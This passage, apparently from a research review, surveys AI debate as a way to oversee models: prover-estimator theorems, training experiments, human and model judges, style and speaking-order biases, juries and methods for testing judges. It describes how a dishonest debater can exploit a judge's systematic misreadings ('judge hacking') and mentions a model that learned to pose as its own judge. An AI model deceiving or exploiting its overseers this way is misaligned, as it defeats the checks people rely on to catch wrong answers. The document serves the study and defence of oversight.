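Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to splitting arguments but changed Bob's job. Bob no longer has to find the flaw and only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. Alice, the prover, then decides where to look more closely. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
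2. Alice states whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round. In the last round, a person judges the claim directly.

Alice earns reward by catching Bob in an inconsistency, and whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Suppose Bob gave a claim a probability of 0.8 and Alice called that too high. Alice splits the claim into two subclaims that must both hold, and Bob's new probabilities imply only a 0.5 chance that they do. On average, Alice gains the difference of 0.3, multiplied by a weight that grows from round to round. If Alice had called the estimate too low, Alice would have lost the same amount. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces Bob's new estimate. Alice also gets a small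 reward at the start, which increases with the probability Bob gives to Alice's answer.

In the 1,000-step argument with one hidden flaw, Alice first divides the steps into ten groups of 100. Bob is sure that exactly one group contains the flaw but doesn't know which, so he gives each group a 90 percent chance of being correct and gives a zero percent chance that all ten are correct. Alice picks a group and divides it into ten parts, and Bob gives each part a 99 percent chance. Alice divides one of these parts into single steps, and Bob gives each step 99.9 percent. Alice picks a step, and the person finds it correct. Bob's estimate was off by only 0.001, so Alice gains almost nothing, whereas in the original game Bob would have lost the whole debate.

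But Bob can give the same probabilities when all 1,000 steps are correct, and Alice would again gain very little. The theorem therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. If ten subclaims must all hold, ρ is 10, because ten separate 1 percent risks can add up to 10 percent. A conclusion that rests on a majority is more stable. If 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, about 100 of those 400, or one in four, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 with 6,000 studies split in the same proportion.

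Under the theorem, if the prover, Alice, can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is ρ-stable, honest play earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, where d is the number of levels of splitting. The theorem also shows that for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob can limit her average payoff to that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. With ρ = 4 and three levels, honest play earns at least 1/256 on average, while some Bob can limit a prover who is right 70 percent of the time to 0.7/256 plus the margin.

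A second theorem gives the consequence for training. It uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then responds as well as possible. If nearly all questions have stable arguments that Alice can carry out, she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every such approximate equilibrium, where ε is a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, she is right more than 95 percent of the time. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this.

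Only honest provers need their arguments to be stable. Bob can defeat a false argument whether or not it is stable, so where the condition fails, the protocol rejects true answers but still doesn't reward false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it can't tell true and false arguments apart when both are unstable. Debaters no longer gain by obfuscating, but honest arguments that resemble obfuscated ones still lose. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example, since one false step can ruin a proof. The researchers suggest having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and using the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

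### One prover, and what counts as hard

If honest arguments have to withstand small errors anyway, a judge may not need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi think it may be unrealistic to assume two debaters of equal ability, one of them truthful. Their alternative uses a single prover and works for robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change, so the judge can spot-check the answers. In their most efficient version, a computation that tolerates errors in 1 percent of answers takes on the order of a hundred checks. The prover must commit to all the answers in advance, using checksums or similar devices, so that it can't change them after learning which ones the judge will check. No single-prover method can work for every computation that consults a black box, because some results depend on every answer being right.

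The version that needs the least computation protects only against provers limited to polynomial time. It relies on cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of data) and assumes that no such prover can find two different sets of data with the same hash. Nobody has proved this computational hardness assumption.

The debate theorems make no assumption of this kind. In the prover-estimator theorem, Bob's computing power is measured relative to Alice's, so the theorem holds whether or not any particular problem is hard. These theorems are therefore unaffected by the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation, released in October 2026, came with a machine-checked proof. The RSA-2048 example does assume that factoring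 is hard. The refutation doesn't overturn this assumption, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still much slower than polynomial, and such factoring methods already existed. The assumption about hashes still stands for the same reason, though faster attacks could make longer hashes necessary. A fast factoring method would invalidate the example but not help anyone find the flaws in the physics arguments.

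### Whether training finds the honest strategy

The prover-estimator theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to train one. The proof builds Bob by correcting his estimates wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. This requires the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. Bob's size also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. For the ten groups in the 1,000-step example, this factor is about a billion. Any safety case built on these theorems has to show separately that training gets close to the strategies they describe.

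Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to try to train language models on this game. They used questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with known answers. The prover and the estimator started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and stronger models judged the final subclaims in place of a person. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover only after every fifth, so that the estimator could adapt to the prover, as the theory recommends.

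Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a standard measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point stayed almost flat. In a sample debate from a run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were close to 0.5 even though it could read the passage. Longer runs with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters did not produce steady improvement either.

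Guan and Hou designed the rewards to follow the theory, and they attribute the failures to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. They call the failures structural but don't think they refute the theory. The evidence for a structural cause is thin. The prover barely changed, so it can't have learned to exploit the estimator, as they suggest in their abstract, or have reached a bad equilibrium. They also list small models, shallow debates and the lack of any test with hidden flaws as limitations. The rewards differed from the theory in one respect, because the estimator learned from the judging models' verdicts on individual subclaims, whereas in the original game its payoff is the opposite of the prover's. The experiment shows that the game is hard to get started with small models, but not what happens when both players are competent.

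Most of the theory assumes that debaters know how the judge will react to every argument, but in training even competent debaters have to learn this from verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who know only that the judge is one of a range of possible judges. After each debate, the debaters see the verdict but never the correct answer, and the measure of success is how many wrong answers the proposer gives.

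In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and the proposer has two arguments to choose from. One is conclusive, so the judge reaches the right verdict whatever the critic replies. With the other, the judge accepts whatever the critic says. A proposer that starts at random has a one in four chance of picking both the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. If the critic then agrees, the proposer wins every time and keeps giving the wrong answer. A critic that always disagrees makes it lose and try something else, and the proposer gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average.

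A critic that aims only to minimise its worst-case losses has no reason to disagree, because in the worst case the proposer always has the conclusive argument and the critic loses whatever it does. Lechner and colleagues recommend judging critics by regret, which counts only the losses they could have avoided. A critic rewarded for actual wins would probably learn to disagree in this example, so the result is mainly a warning to theorists about which goal to assume.

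Debaters can minimize regret and still make many mistakes. In another example, the correct answer is the same for almost every question, but the winning argument changes arbitrarily from one question to the next. Opposed debaters with the best possible worst-case regret can still be wrong half the time, while two debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues take this as a reason to explore training with cooperating debaters. However, a developer can't directly reward debaters for making fewer mistakes without knowing the correct answers, and rewarding them for agreement would again risk matching lies.

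Wrong verdicts do more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary learning. A program that learns from labelled examples can reduce its error rate to roughly the share of labels that are wrong. Lechner and colleagues constructed a set of judges for which cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average if every verdict is right, however many questions they face. If 10 verdicts in 1,000 are wrong, no strategy can guarantee fewer than 15 mistakes on average, and at that rate the mistakes continue for as long as training does. For harder sets of judges the damage is greater, because the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of wrong verdicts multiplied by the number of mistakes the debaters would make even with perfect verdicts.

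## Choosing a judge and measuring its errors

The debate theorems don't cover judges who make systematic errors, and both people and models make them. The judge can be a person, a weaker model or a panel, and each fails in different ways.

### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues compared these options in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using 507 decisions by human judges and more than 75,000 by models. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The participant then chose between two more specific claims. In the supersonic example, one claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining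 an existing market, and the other was that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided the idea was not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific claims for three rounds, and the participant chose again.

The researchers used the general question to balance the groups, aiming for about half the judges to start with a true general belief and half with a false one. Where a sample was lopsided, they removed responses at random from the larger side. Without balancing, a group that mostly knew the answers would score well regardless of what the debate contributed. Balancing also left enough people on each side to count those who gave up a correct answer because of a debate.

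Among the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, but confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a bigger increase than the debate judges reported.

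The human figures are close to chance. Tossing a coin for each of the 92 questions would usually give between 40 and 60 percent right answers, and human accuracy was within that range both before and after debate. The people who changed their minds provide better evidence. Of those 23 people, 19 moved to the right answer. If they had switched at random, about 14 would have done so, because more people started out wrong than right.

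The comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and finished nine points above it, but with groups this small, a nine-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance. The groups were also imperfectly balanced, since 48 of the 80 consultancy judges began with the true general belief, compared with 47 of the 92 debate judges.

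For the same debates, the average also depends on how many judges began with a true general belief. Those judges reached 70.2 percent accuracy after debate. Judges who began with a false belief improved more, from 20 to 44.4 percent, but still did worse than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people hold stronger beliefs. Debate outperformed consultancy by 10 percent overall. The improvement was 15.2 percent for judges with mainstream beliefs and only 4.7 percent for sceptics, so debate did least for the people who most needed correcting. The pattern was reversed in the study of unfamiliar technologies, though the differences between groups in that study are not statistically significant. One conjecture is that a false belief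 about supersonic aircraft may be little more than a guess and easy to give up, while a false belief about climate change may be part of a person's politics.

Judges can also have prior beliefs about the AI system itself. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. They told participants that most of the answers were correct, and 75 percent were. Participants read each answer and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

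The guidance made no significant difference. People with it were right 73 percent of the time, and people without it 74 percent. Accepting every answer unread would have done at least as well. Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. In many of their written explanations, they treated a failure to find any contradiction as confirmation.

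A preliminary experiment by the same team came closer to debate. GPT-3.5 alone got 75 percent of the questions right, and people who talked to it before answering got 69 percent. People who also read one argument for each option got 73 percent, not significantly different from the model alone. Recchia and colleagues stress that their null results apply only to these simple methods, and neither experiment involved several rounds of debate. But a judge in a proposer-critic debate also reads the AI system's answer before hearing any objection, and may start inclined to believe it.

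### Style and speaking order

An honest debater is supposed to win because the facts are easier to defend, so a judge who can be swayed by style is a problem even if they have no strong prior beliefs. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each of 369 participants read a debate about a detective story they had not read. One debater accused the true culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both used the same evidence.

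The researchers rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways: anchoring the reader on information introduced early, adding length, using logical fallacies or adding jargon. The rewritten side was sometimes the honest one and sometimes the dishonest one, which separates the effect of style from the effect of being right. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side with an even chance of winning would therefore win about 59 percent of the time.

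The estimated effects of the individual manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for added length, but too few people saw each type for any effect, or any difference between effects, to be statistically significant.

The design also favoured finding an effect. Before showing the dialogues to people, Liu and colleagues tried each one on six language models. They kept a manipulated dialogue only if it moved at least one model's verdict towards the rewritten side and moved none away, and they regenerated the rest. The 8.6 points therefore describe manipulations that had already swayed a model, though a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked. The researchers also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the fallacy or the padding. In a real debate it could, which might help the judge. The 30 percent of participants who correctly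 identified the manipulated side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else.

Speaking order made a bigger difference than style. Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. However, the experiment used only four stories, and the honest side always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier. The model judges in the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues favored the second speaker, so a developer can't assume that one correction will suit every judge.

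### Weaker models as judges

Models cost much less than human judges and can judge every answer in a training run. Their results in the technology debates were mixed. The figures below are for models that were not told what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
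| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |

The models' training data probably included most of the facts, so a debate could tell them little and could make their verdicts less accurate. People mostly didn't know the answers. The difference between human and model judges is therefore partly due to what they already knew. If the only goal were correct verdicts on these questions, asking almost any of these models directly would have worked better than showing people a debate.

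To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues told some models to adopt a true or a false general belief, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50 percent. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3 to 60.1 percent and that of GPT-4o from 53.8 to 60.9 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 52.3 to 50.8 percent. Claude's accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent when it was given the true belief, but fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent when it was given the false one. The researchers had instructed the judge to answer from an assigned point of view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

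Debate may work best when the judge is neither too weak to follow the arguments nor too close in ability to the debaters, which could explain the mixed results. Gemma-3-4B would then be too weak and Claude Sonnet 4 too close. But people also gained from debate, even though they are presumably the furthest behind the debaters on these subjects. Carro and colleagues didn't directly vary the gap in ability between judge and debaters, and they call this explanation tentative.

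A judge may also reward skill in arguing. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured this with 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had split on every case, so none had an agreed right answer. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model judges (some were the same model with different amounts of reasoning) decided which party should win.

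Because the experimenters assigned advocates to sides at random, an advocate should win half its cases if the judge considers only the merits. A judge's persuadability score is the difference between an advocate's actual win rate and one half. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases against another, the judge's score for that pair is 0.25, and if it wins all 100, the score is 0.5. Every judge was persuadable to some degree. Stronger advocates typically won between 58 and 71 percent of cases, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63 and more than 90 percent.

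A judge can get a low score by analysing the case independently, but also by failing to tell good arguments from bad and choosing at random or by position. Suttle and Lillis found signs of this failure in some models. A high score isn't always a fault, because the stronger advocate may win by raising a legal point that the other missed. Experts also disagree on these cases, which leaves more room for persuasion than a question with a clear answer would.

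Most debate experiments use two copies of one model, which should keep the advocates evenly matched. One copy could still gain an advantage if a developer trained only that copy or gave it more time to reason.

### Judge hacking and the case for juries

A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform when a debater tries to exploit it. Suppose Alice falsely claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 50,100, when the true total is 50,000. The judge reads every number correctly except one, which it always reads as 148 instead of 48. If Alice knows which number the judge misreads, she can put her whole error of 100 there. Bob correctly follows the false subtotals down to that number, but the judge looks it up and confirms 148. Alice wins every time, even though the judge reads 1,023 of the 1,024 numbers correctly.

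A random error would be much less useful to Alice, because she couldn't plan for it and the judge could catch it by looking again. A systematic error recurs in the same kind of case, so a debater can find it and exploit it. Training can teach a model to do this without anyone intending it, as when the model in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues learned to pose as its own judge.

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues, in Carro and colleagues' summary, that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and that the judge has to be reliable on any claim a debater could steer the debate towards. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that the institute's own sketch of a safety case for debate and Anthropic's research agenda both identify this weakness.

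Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. Suppose three judges each misread 1 percent of the numbers, or about ten of the 1,024 on the list, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two of them misread any particular number is only about 3 in 10,000, so on roughly three lists out of four, Alice could not fool a majority about any number. But if the judges are three copies of one model and misread the same ten numbers, the jury gives no protection. A debater arguing in ordinary language also has far more than 1,024 claims to choose from, so even a diverse jury only makes it harder to find one that fools a majority.

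### What panels have achieved

The technology study offers a partial test. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their human judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. Under majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before debate to 62.5 percent after it. When each vote was weighted by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the best result for people in the study. After debate, the two voting rules differed by only two groups out of 72, which is weak evidence on whether to weight votes by confidence.

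Much of that gain came from the debate itself. Among the 216 individual judges, 19.9 percent switched to the right answer and 6.9 percent switched away from it, a net gain of 13 points before any votes were combined. Voting should add less. If three judges are each right 60 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, voting lowers accuracy when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. Voting reduces scattered mistakes but keeps those that most of the panel shares. With weighted voting, groups in which most members began with a true general belief reached 86.1 percent accuracy, compared with 44.4 percent for groups in which most began with a false one.

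Discussing the debate did not make human judges more accurate. Groups that talked for three to ten minutes afterward went from 63 to 62.2 percent accuracy, while their confidence rose by about five points.

Panels of models did worse. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with different assigned beliefs gained about three points from debate under either voting rule, which is not statistically significant, and seven copies did no better. When the copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. Judges in the minority gave up their answer more than half the time, while judges in the majority did so about 5 percent of the time. In panels that could end without agreement, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they held the true belief than when they held the false one.

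Seven-member panels drawn from five different models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 percent through discussion. Carro and colleagues also gave these judges different demographic personas, so either the mix of models or the personas could explain the gain. They didn't try voting with mixed panels, which would have been the most direct test of the case for juries.

Different models may still make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-member jury of small models judged 89.61 percent of answers correctly. This was only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge, and the jury cost three times as much. The ten possible three-member juries drawn from the top five judges all scored within one percentage point of one another, because those judges shared most of their errors.

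*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a way to measure how much judges' mistakes overlap. The researchers recorded each judge's pattern of mistakes on 1,000 labelled items, separately for easy, medium and hard ones. They then simulated panels whose members made those mistakes independently, and compared the accuracy of the simulated and real majority votes. If the real panel is less accurate, its members share mistakes more often than the items' difficulty would explain. The panel of nine models had the equivalent of two independent votes.

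So far, juries have worked better for people than for models, and the evidence for people comes from one study with 72 groups. None of this evidence tests the danger that led Voudouris and colleagues to propose juries, because the debaters argued for statements that the experimenters had assigned and could not search for claims that would fool the whole panel.

### Judging work that has no answer key

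For work such as research plans, a developer can compare the judge's choices with experts' labels of which of two proposals is better. These labels are an imperfect substitute for ground truth, since experts may disagree. A small test also gives only weak evidence of the judge's accuracy. On 100 pairs of proposals, a judge that guessed at random would often agree with the experts anywhere from 40 to 60 percent of the time.

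The method that Suttle and Lillis used on split appeal cases needs no labels. It measures how much verdicts depend on the advocate, but not whether the verdicts are correct. A debate might draw out considerations that a judge would miss when comparing two proposals without one, but a judge that can't recognise the better proposal may also fail to recognise the better argument.

### Testing a judge before use

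A developer can find many of these errors before relying on a judge's verdicts. The basic test is to give the judge cases with known answers, and the same cases can be used to test people, models and panels.

1. Collect questions from the kind of work the judge will have to assess, each with a right answer and a wrong one. Use wrong answers that the debaters actually produce, since errors invented for the test may be easier to spot.
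2. Record the judge's verdict before the debate and again after it. For human judges, also record what they believe about the subject and how often they expect the AI system to be right.
3. Run each case with both speaking orders. In a simultaneous debate, the developer can swap the two arguments on the page. A sequential debate has to be run again with the other side starting.
4. Lengthen one side's argument without adding any substance, then do the same for the other side. Repeat this with jargon and with any other style that the debaters tend to use.
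5. Ask for the verdict again without changing anything, then challenge it. *Jagged Judges* (2026) found that model judges often reverse their verdicts when challenged, and accuracy on known answers gives little warning of this.
6. Count how often the judge accepts a wrong answer and how often it rejects a right one, and report the two rates separately for each condition.

The last step matters because judges that make different errors can have the same accuracy. Suppose one judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, and another accepts 60 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. If half the answers are right, both judges are 75 percent accurate. In training, the first would reward four times as many wrong answers as the second. *Can we trust the judge* proposes modelling human judges with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell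 right from wrong from the general tendency to say yes. Under that model, the two judges are equally able and differ only in how readily they accept answers.

In one set of 988 cases tested by Elasky and colleagues, letting the judge read the full debate instead of only the opening speeches made it more lenient but barely changed its total error rate. With the full debate, it accepted a wrong answer in 14.9 percent of cases and rejected a right one in 7.5 percent, for a total of 22.4 percent. With only the openings, the figures were 11.1 and 11.4 percent, for a total of 22.6 percent after rounding. Across the study, accepting wrong answers made up at least 70 percent of the judge's errors in 14 of 20 combinations of models, tasks and formats.

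How much these errors matter depends on how often the proposer is right. The lenient judge in the example above accepts 40 percent of wrong answers. If nine answers in ten are right, only about 5 percent of the answers it accepts will be wrong. If half are right, the share rises to 31 percent. A judge that looks safe on easy questions can therefore be unsafe on hard ones, even if its error rates stay the same. The developer should also compare the judge's accuracy with the score it would get by accepting every answer. The freelancers who checked GPT-4 failed to beat that score.

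Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If a judge accepts 10 of 100 wrong answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 percent. Splitting those 100 cases by speaking order, length and subject leaves too few in each group to detect anything but a large bias. Using the same cases in several conditions makes comparisons more precise, but a human judge should see each case only once.

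For a panel, the developer should run the whole test on every member, then check how often the members are wrong about the same cases. Stated confidence can also help identify which judgments are more likely to be right. In the technology study, people who gave a confidence of at least 85 after the debate were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61.3 percent for everyone in the same pool. But relying only on these confident judges would leave more than 70 percent of the cases undecided.

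Even a large test covers only the arguments someone thought to include, and a debater in training will try others. Before training debaters against a judge, a developer can pay people, or train a separate model, to win debates for wrong answers by any means the rules allow. Every argument that succeeds shows where the judge is weak and can become a new test case.

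## Testing whether debate beats simpler checks

A judge that passes those tests may do as well without a debate. Debate takes extra calls to expensive models, so a developer needs to know whether it leads to better verdicts than cheaper checks, such as having the judge read only the answer.

### The same judge and the same answers

The comparison keeps the judge and the answers fixed and changes only what else the judge reads. A proposer first answers a few hundred questions whose correct answers are known. The judge then decides whether each of the proposer's answers is correct in three separate runs: with only the question and the answer, with a consultant's defence of the answer, and with a debate about it. If the proposer wrote new answers for each run, one batch might happen to be easier to judge, and the resulting difference in the judge's accuracy would look like an effect of debate.

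Counting correct verdicts is a poor way to score this test when most of the answers are right. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is correct 70 percent of the time but useless as a check. Macro-F1 reveals this by scoring right and wrong answers separately and averaging the two scores. The score for right answers is twice the number of right answers the judge accepted, divided by the total it accepted plus the total that were right. For the judge that accepts everything, that is 2 × 70 / (100 + 70), or 0.82. The score for wrong answers uses the same formula with rejections. It is zero here because the judge rejected nothing, so the average is 0.41.

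Another judge accepts 66 of the 70 right answers and rejects 15 of the 30 wrong ones, so its accuracy is 81 percent. It accepts 81 answers in all and rejects 19. Its F1 score is 2 × 66 / (81 + 70), or 0.87, for right answers and 2 × 15 / (19 + 30), or 0.61, for wrong ones. The average of these, its macro-F1, is 0.74. The two judges differ by 11 points in accuracy and 33 points in macro-F1.

### Experiments with stories

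The first tests with written arguments used people as judges and found no benefit from the arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for a right or wrong answer to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to choose between two answers, with the story in front of them. In some rounds they also saw short passages the writers had picked, and in others both the passages and the arguments. Judges did worst with only the story and best with the passages but no arguments.

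Those arguments included no rebuttals, so Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They chose 16 judges who had done well in a pilot, gave them up to five minutes and let them decline to answer. Judges who saw no arguments chose the right answer 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 72.2 percent for judges who read the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference could be due to chance.

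Debate did better when the judge could not read the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, people who had read the story debated in front of judges who hadn't. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after debate and 74 percent after assigned consultancy, though at least one reader disputed whether that difference was statistically significant. The study's AI debaters argued much worse than the people did.

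A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI models as the debaters. Both had the story and a tool that marked genuine quotations as verified. Human judges who could not read the story were right 88 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 60 percent. In another 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task. When the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, debate also beat having the judge answer without help. On the other tasks, debate had mixed results against the unaided judge.

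Debate probably helped in these experiments mainly by giving the judge information. One question in the two-turn study was whether an alien ship meant to deliver its passengers to its master or to bounty hunters. A judge who can't read the story can't know that it never mentions bounty hunters. A consultant arguing for the bounty hunters won't volunteer this, but an opponent will. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the errors in the 2023 consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Judges who can read the story can look for the evidence themselves, and may need only a pointer to the right passage. That would explain why passages helped the judges in the 2022 experiment but arguments didn't.

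Debate's success when the story is hidden from the judge is weak evidence that it helps when the judge can read the whole program or proof but can't tell whether it's correct.

### Code and logic puzzles with nothing hidden

Elasky and colleagues tested this harder case in May 2026. Proposers either wrote programs for 976 competition problems or attempted 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Hidden tests graded the programs. Each puzzle required inferring a rule from example grids and producing a new grid exactly. The judge saw the full problem and the proposed answer, but was weaker than the debaters in all five pairings of models. For example, Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5 percent of the puzzles by itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 percent.

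The critic could agree with the proposer, and the baseline was open consultancy. The table gives macro-F1 scores, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the gains. The critic's score is calculated from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues published, counting its decision to agree or disagree as a verdict.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Judge alone | Critic alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy, in points |
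|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

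Debate helped in three pairings and made no measurable difference in two, though the test could have missed gains of up to about three to five points there. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 the more robust figure, so they put the gains at 7 to 16 points.

Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers than they did after consultancy. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, accepted wrong answers fell from 18.3 percent of all cases to 8.3 percent. The drop was 9.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.3 for Qwen3.5-35B. None of the three judges rejected more right answers after debate than after consultancy.

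The picture changes if the comparison is with the judge alone. Claude Opus 4.5 made these errors, as percentages of all cases:

| What the judge read | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| Consultancy | 27.7% | 2.5% |
| Debate | 18.5% | 0.8% |

The consultant's explanations helped this judge recognise correct solutions but also made wrong ones more convincing. Debate undid most of that harm, but the judge still accepted slightly more wrong answers after a debate than it did alone. Its improvement over judging alone came entirely from accepting right answers it would otherwise have rejected.

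Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only that statement gave the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time as judges who read the full debate. For the Opus pairing, a full debate cost about $1.55 per puzzle, the critic's opening with a verdict cost $0.76, and a verdict on the answer alone cost $0.43, not counting the cost of producing the answer. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which this experiment did not involve.

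### What the critic has to add

Elasky and colleagues explain the difference between the pairings with two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says.

The table illustrates the first condition. In the three successful pairings, the critic scored 12 to 20 points higher than the judge did alone. In the other two, the Qwen critic scored less than a point higher than its judge, and the gpt-oss critic scored about six points lower. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone wasn't enough for a pairing to succeed.

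Two of the transcripts illustrate the second condition. One programming problem requires a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, and the proposer's program attempted any total of *n* or more. Qwen3.5-35B, judging alone, went through the sample cases and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. The judge then worked through a three-node tree, found that its total must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

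In the other debate, the critic warned the judge, gpt-oss-20B, that a program failed when its input was zero. The program prints 4, but the right output is 1. The judge wrote a table in which the program had a special rule for zero. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with 99 percent confidence.

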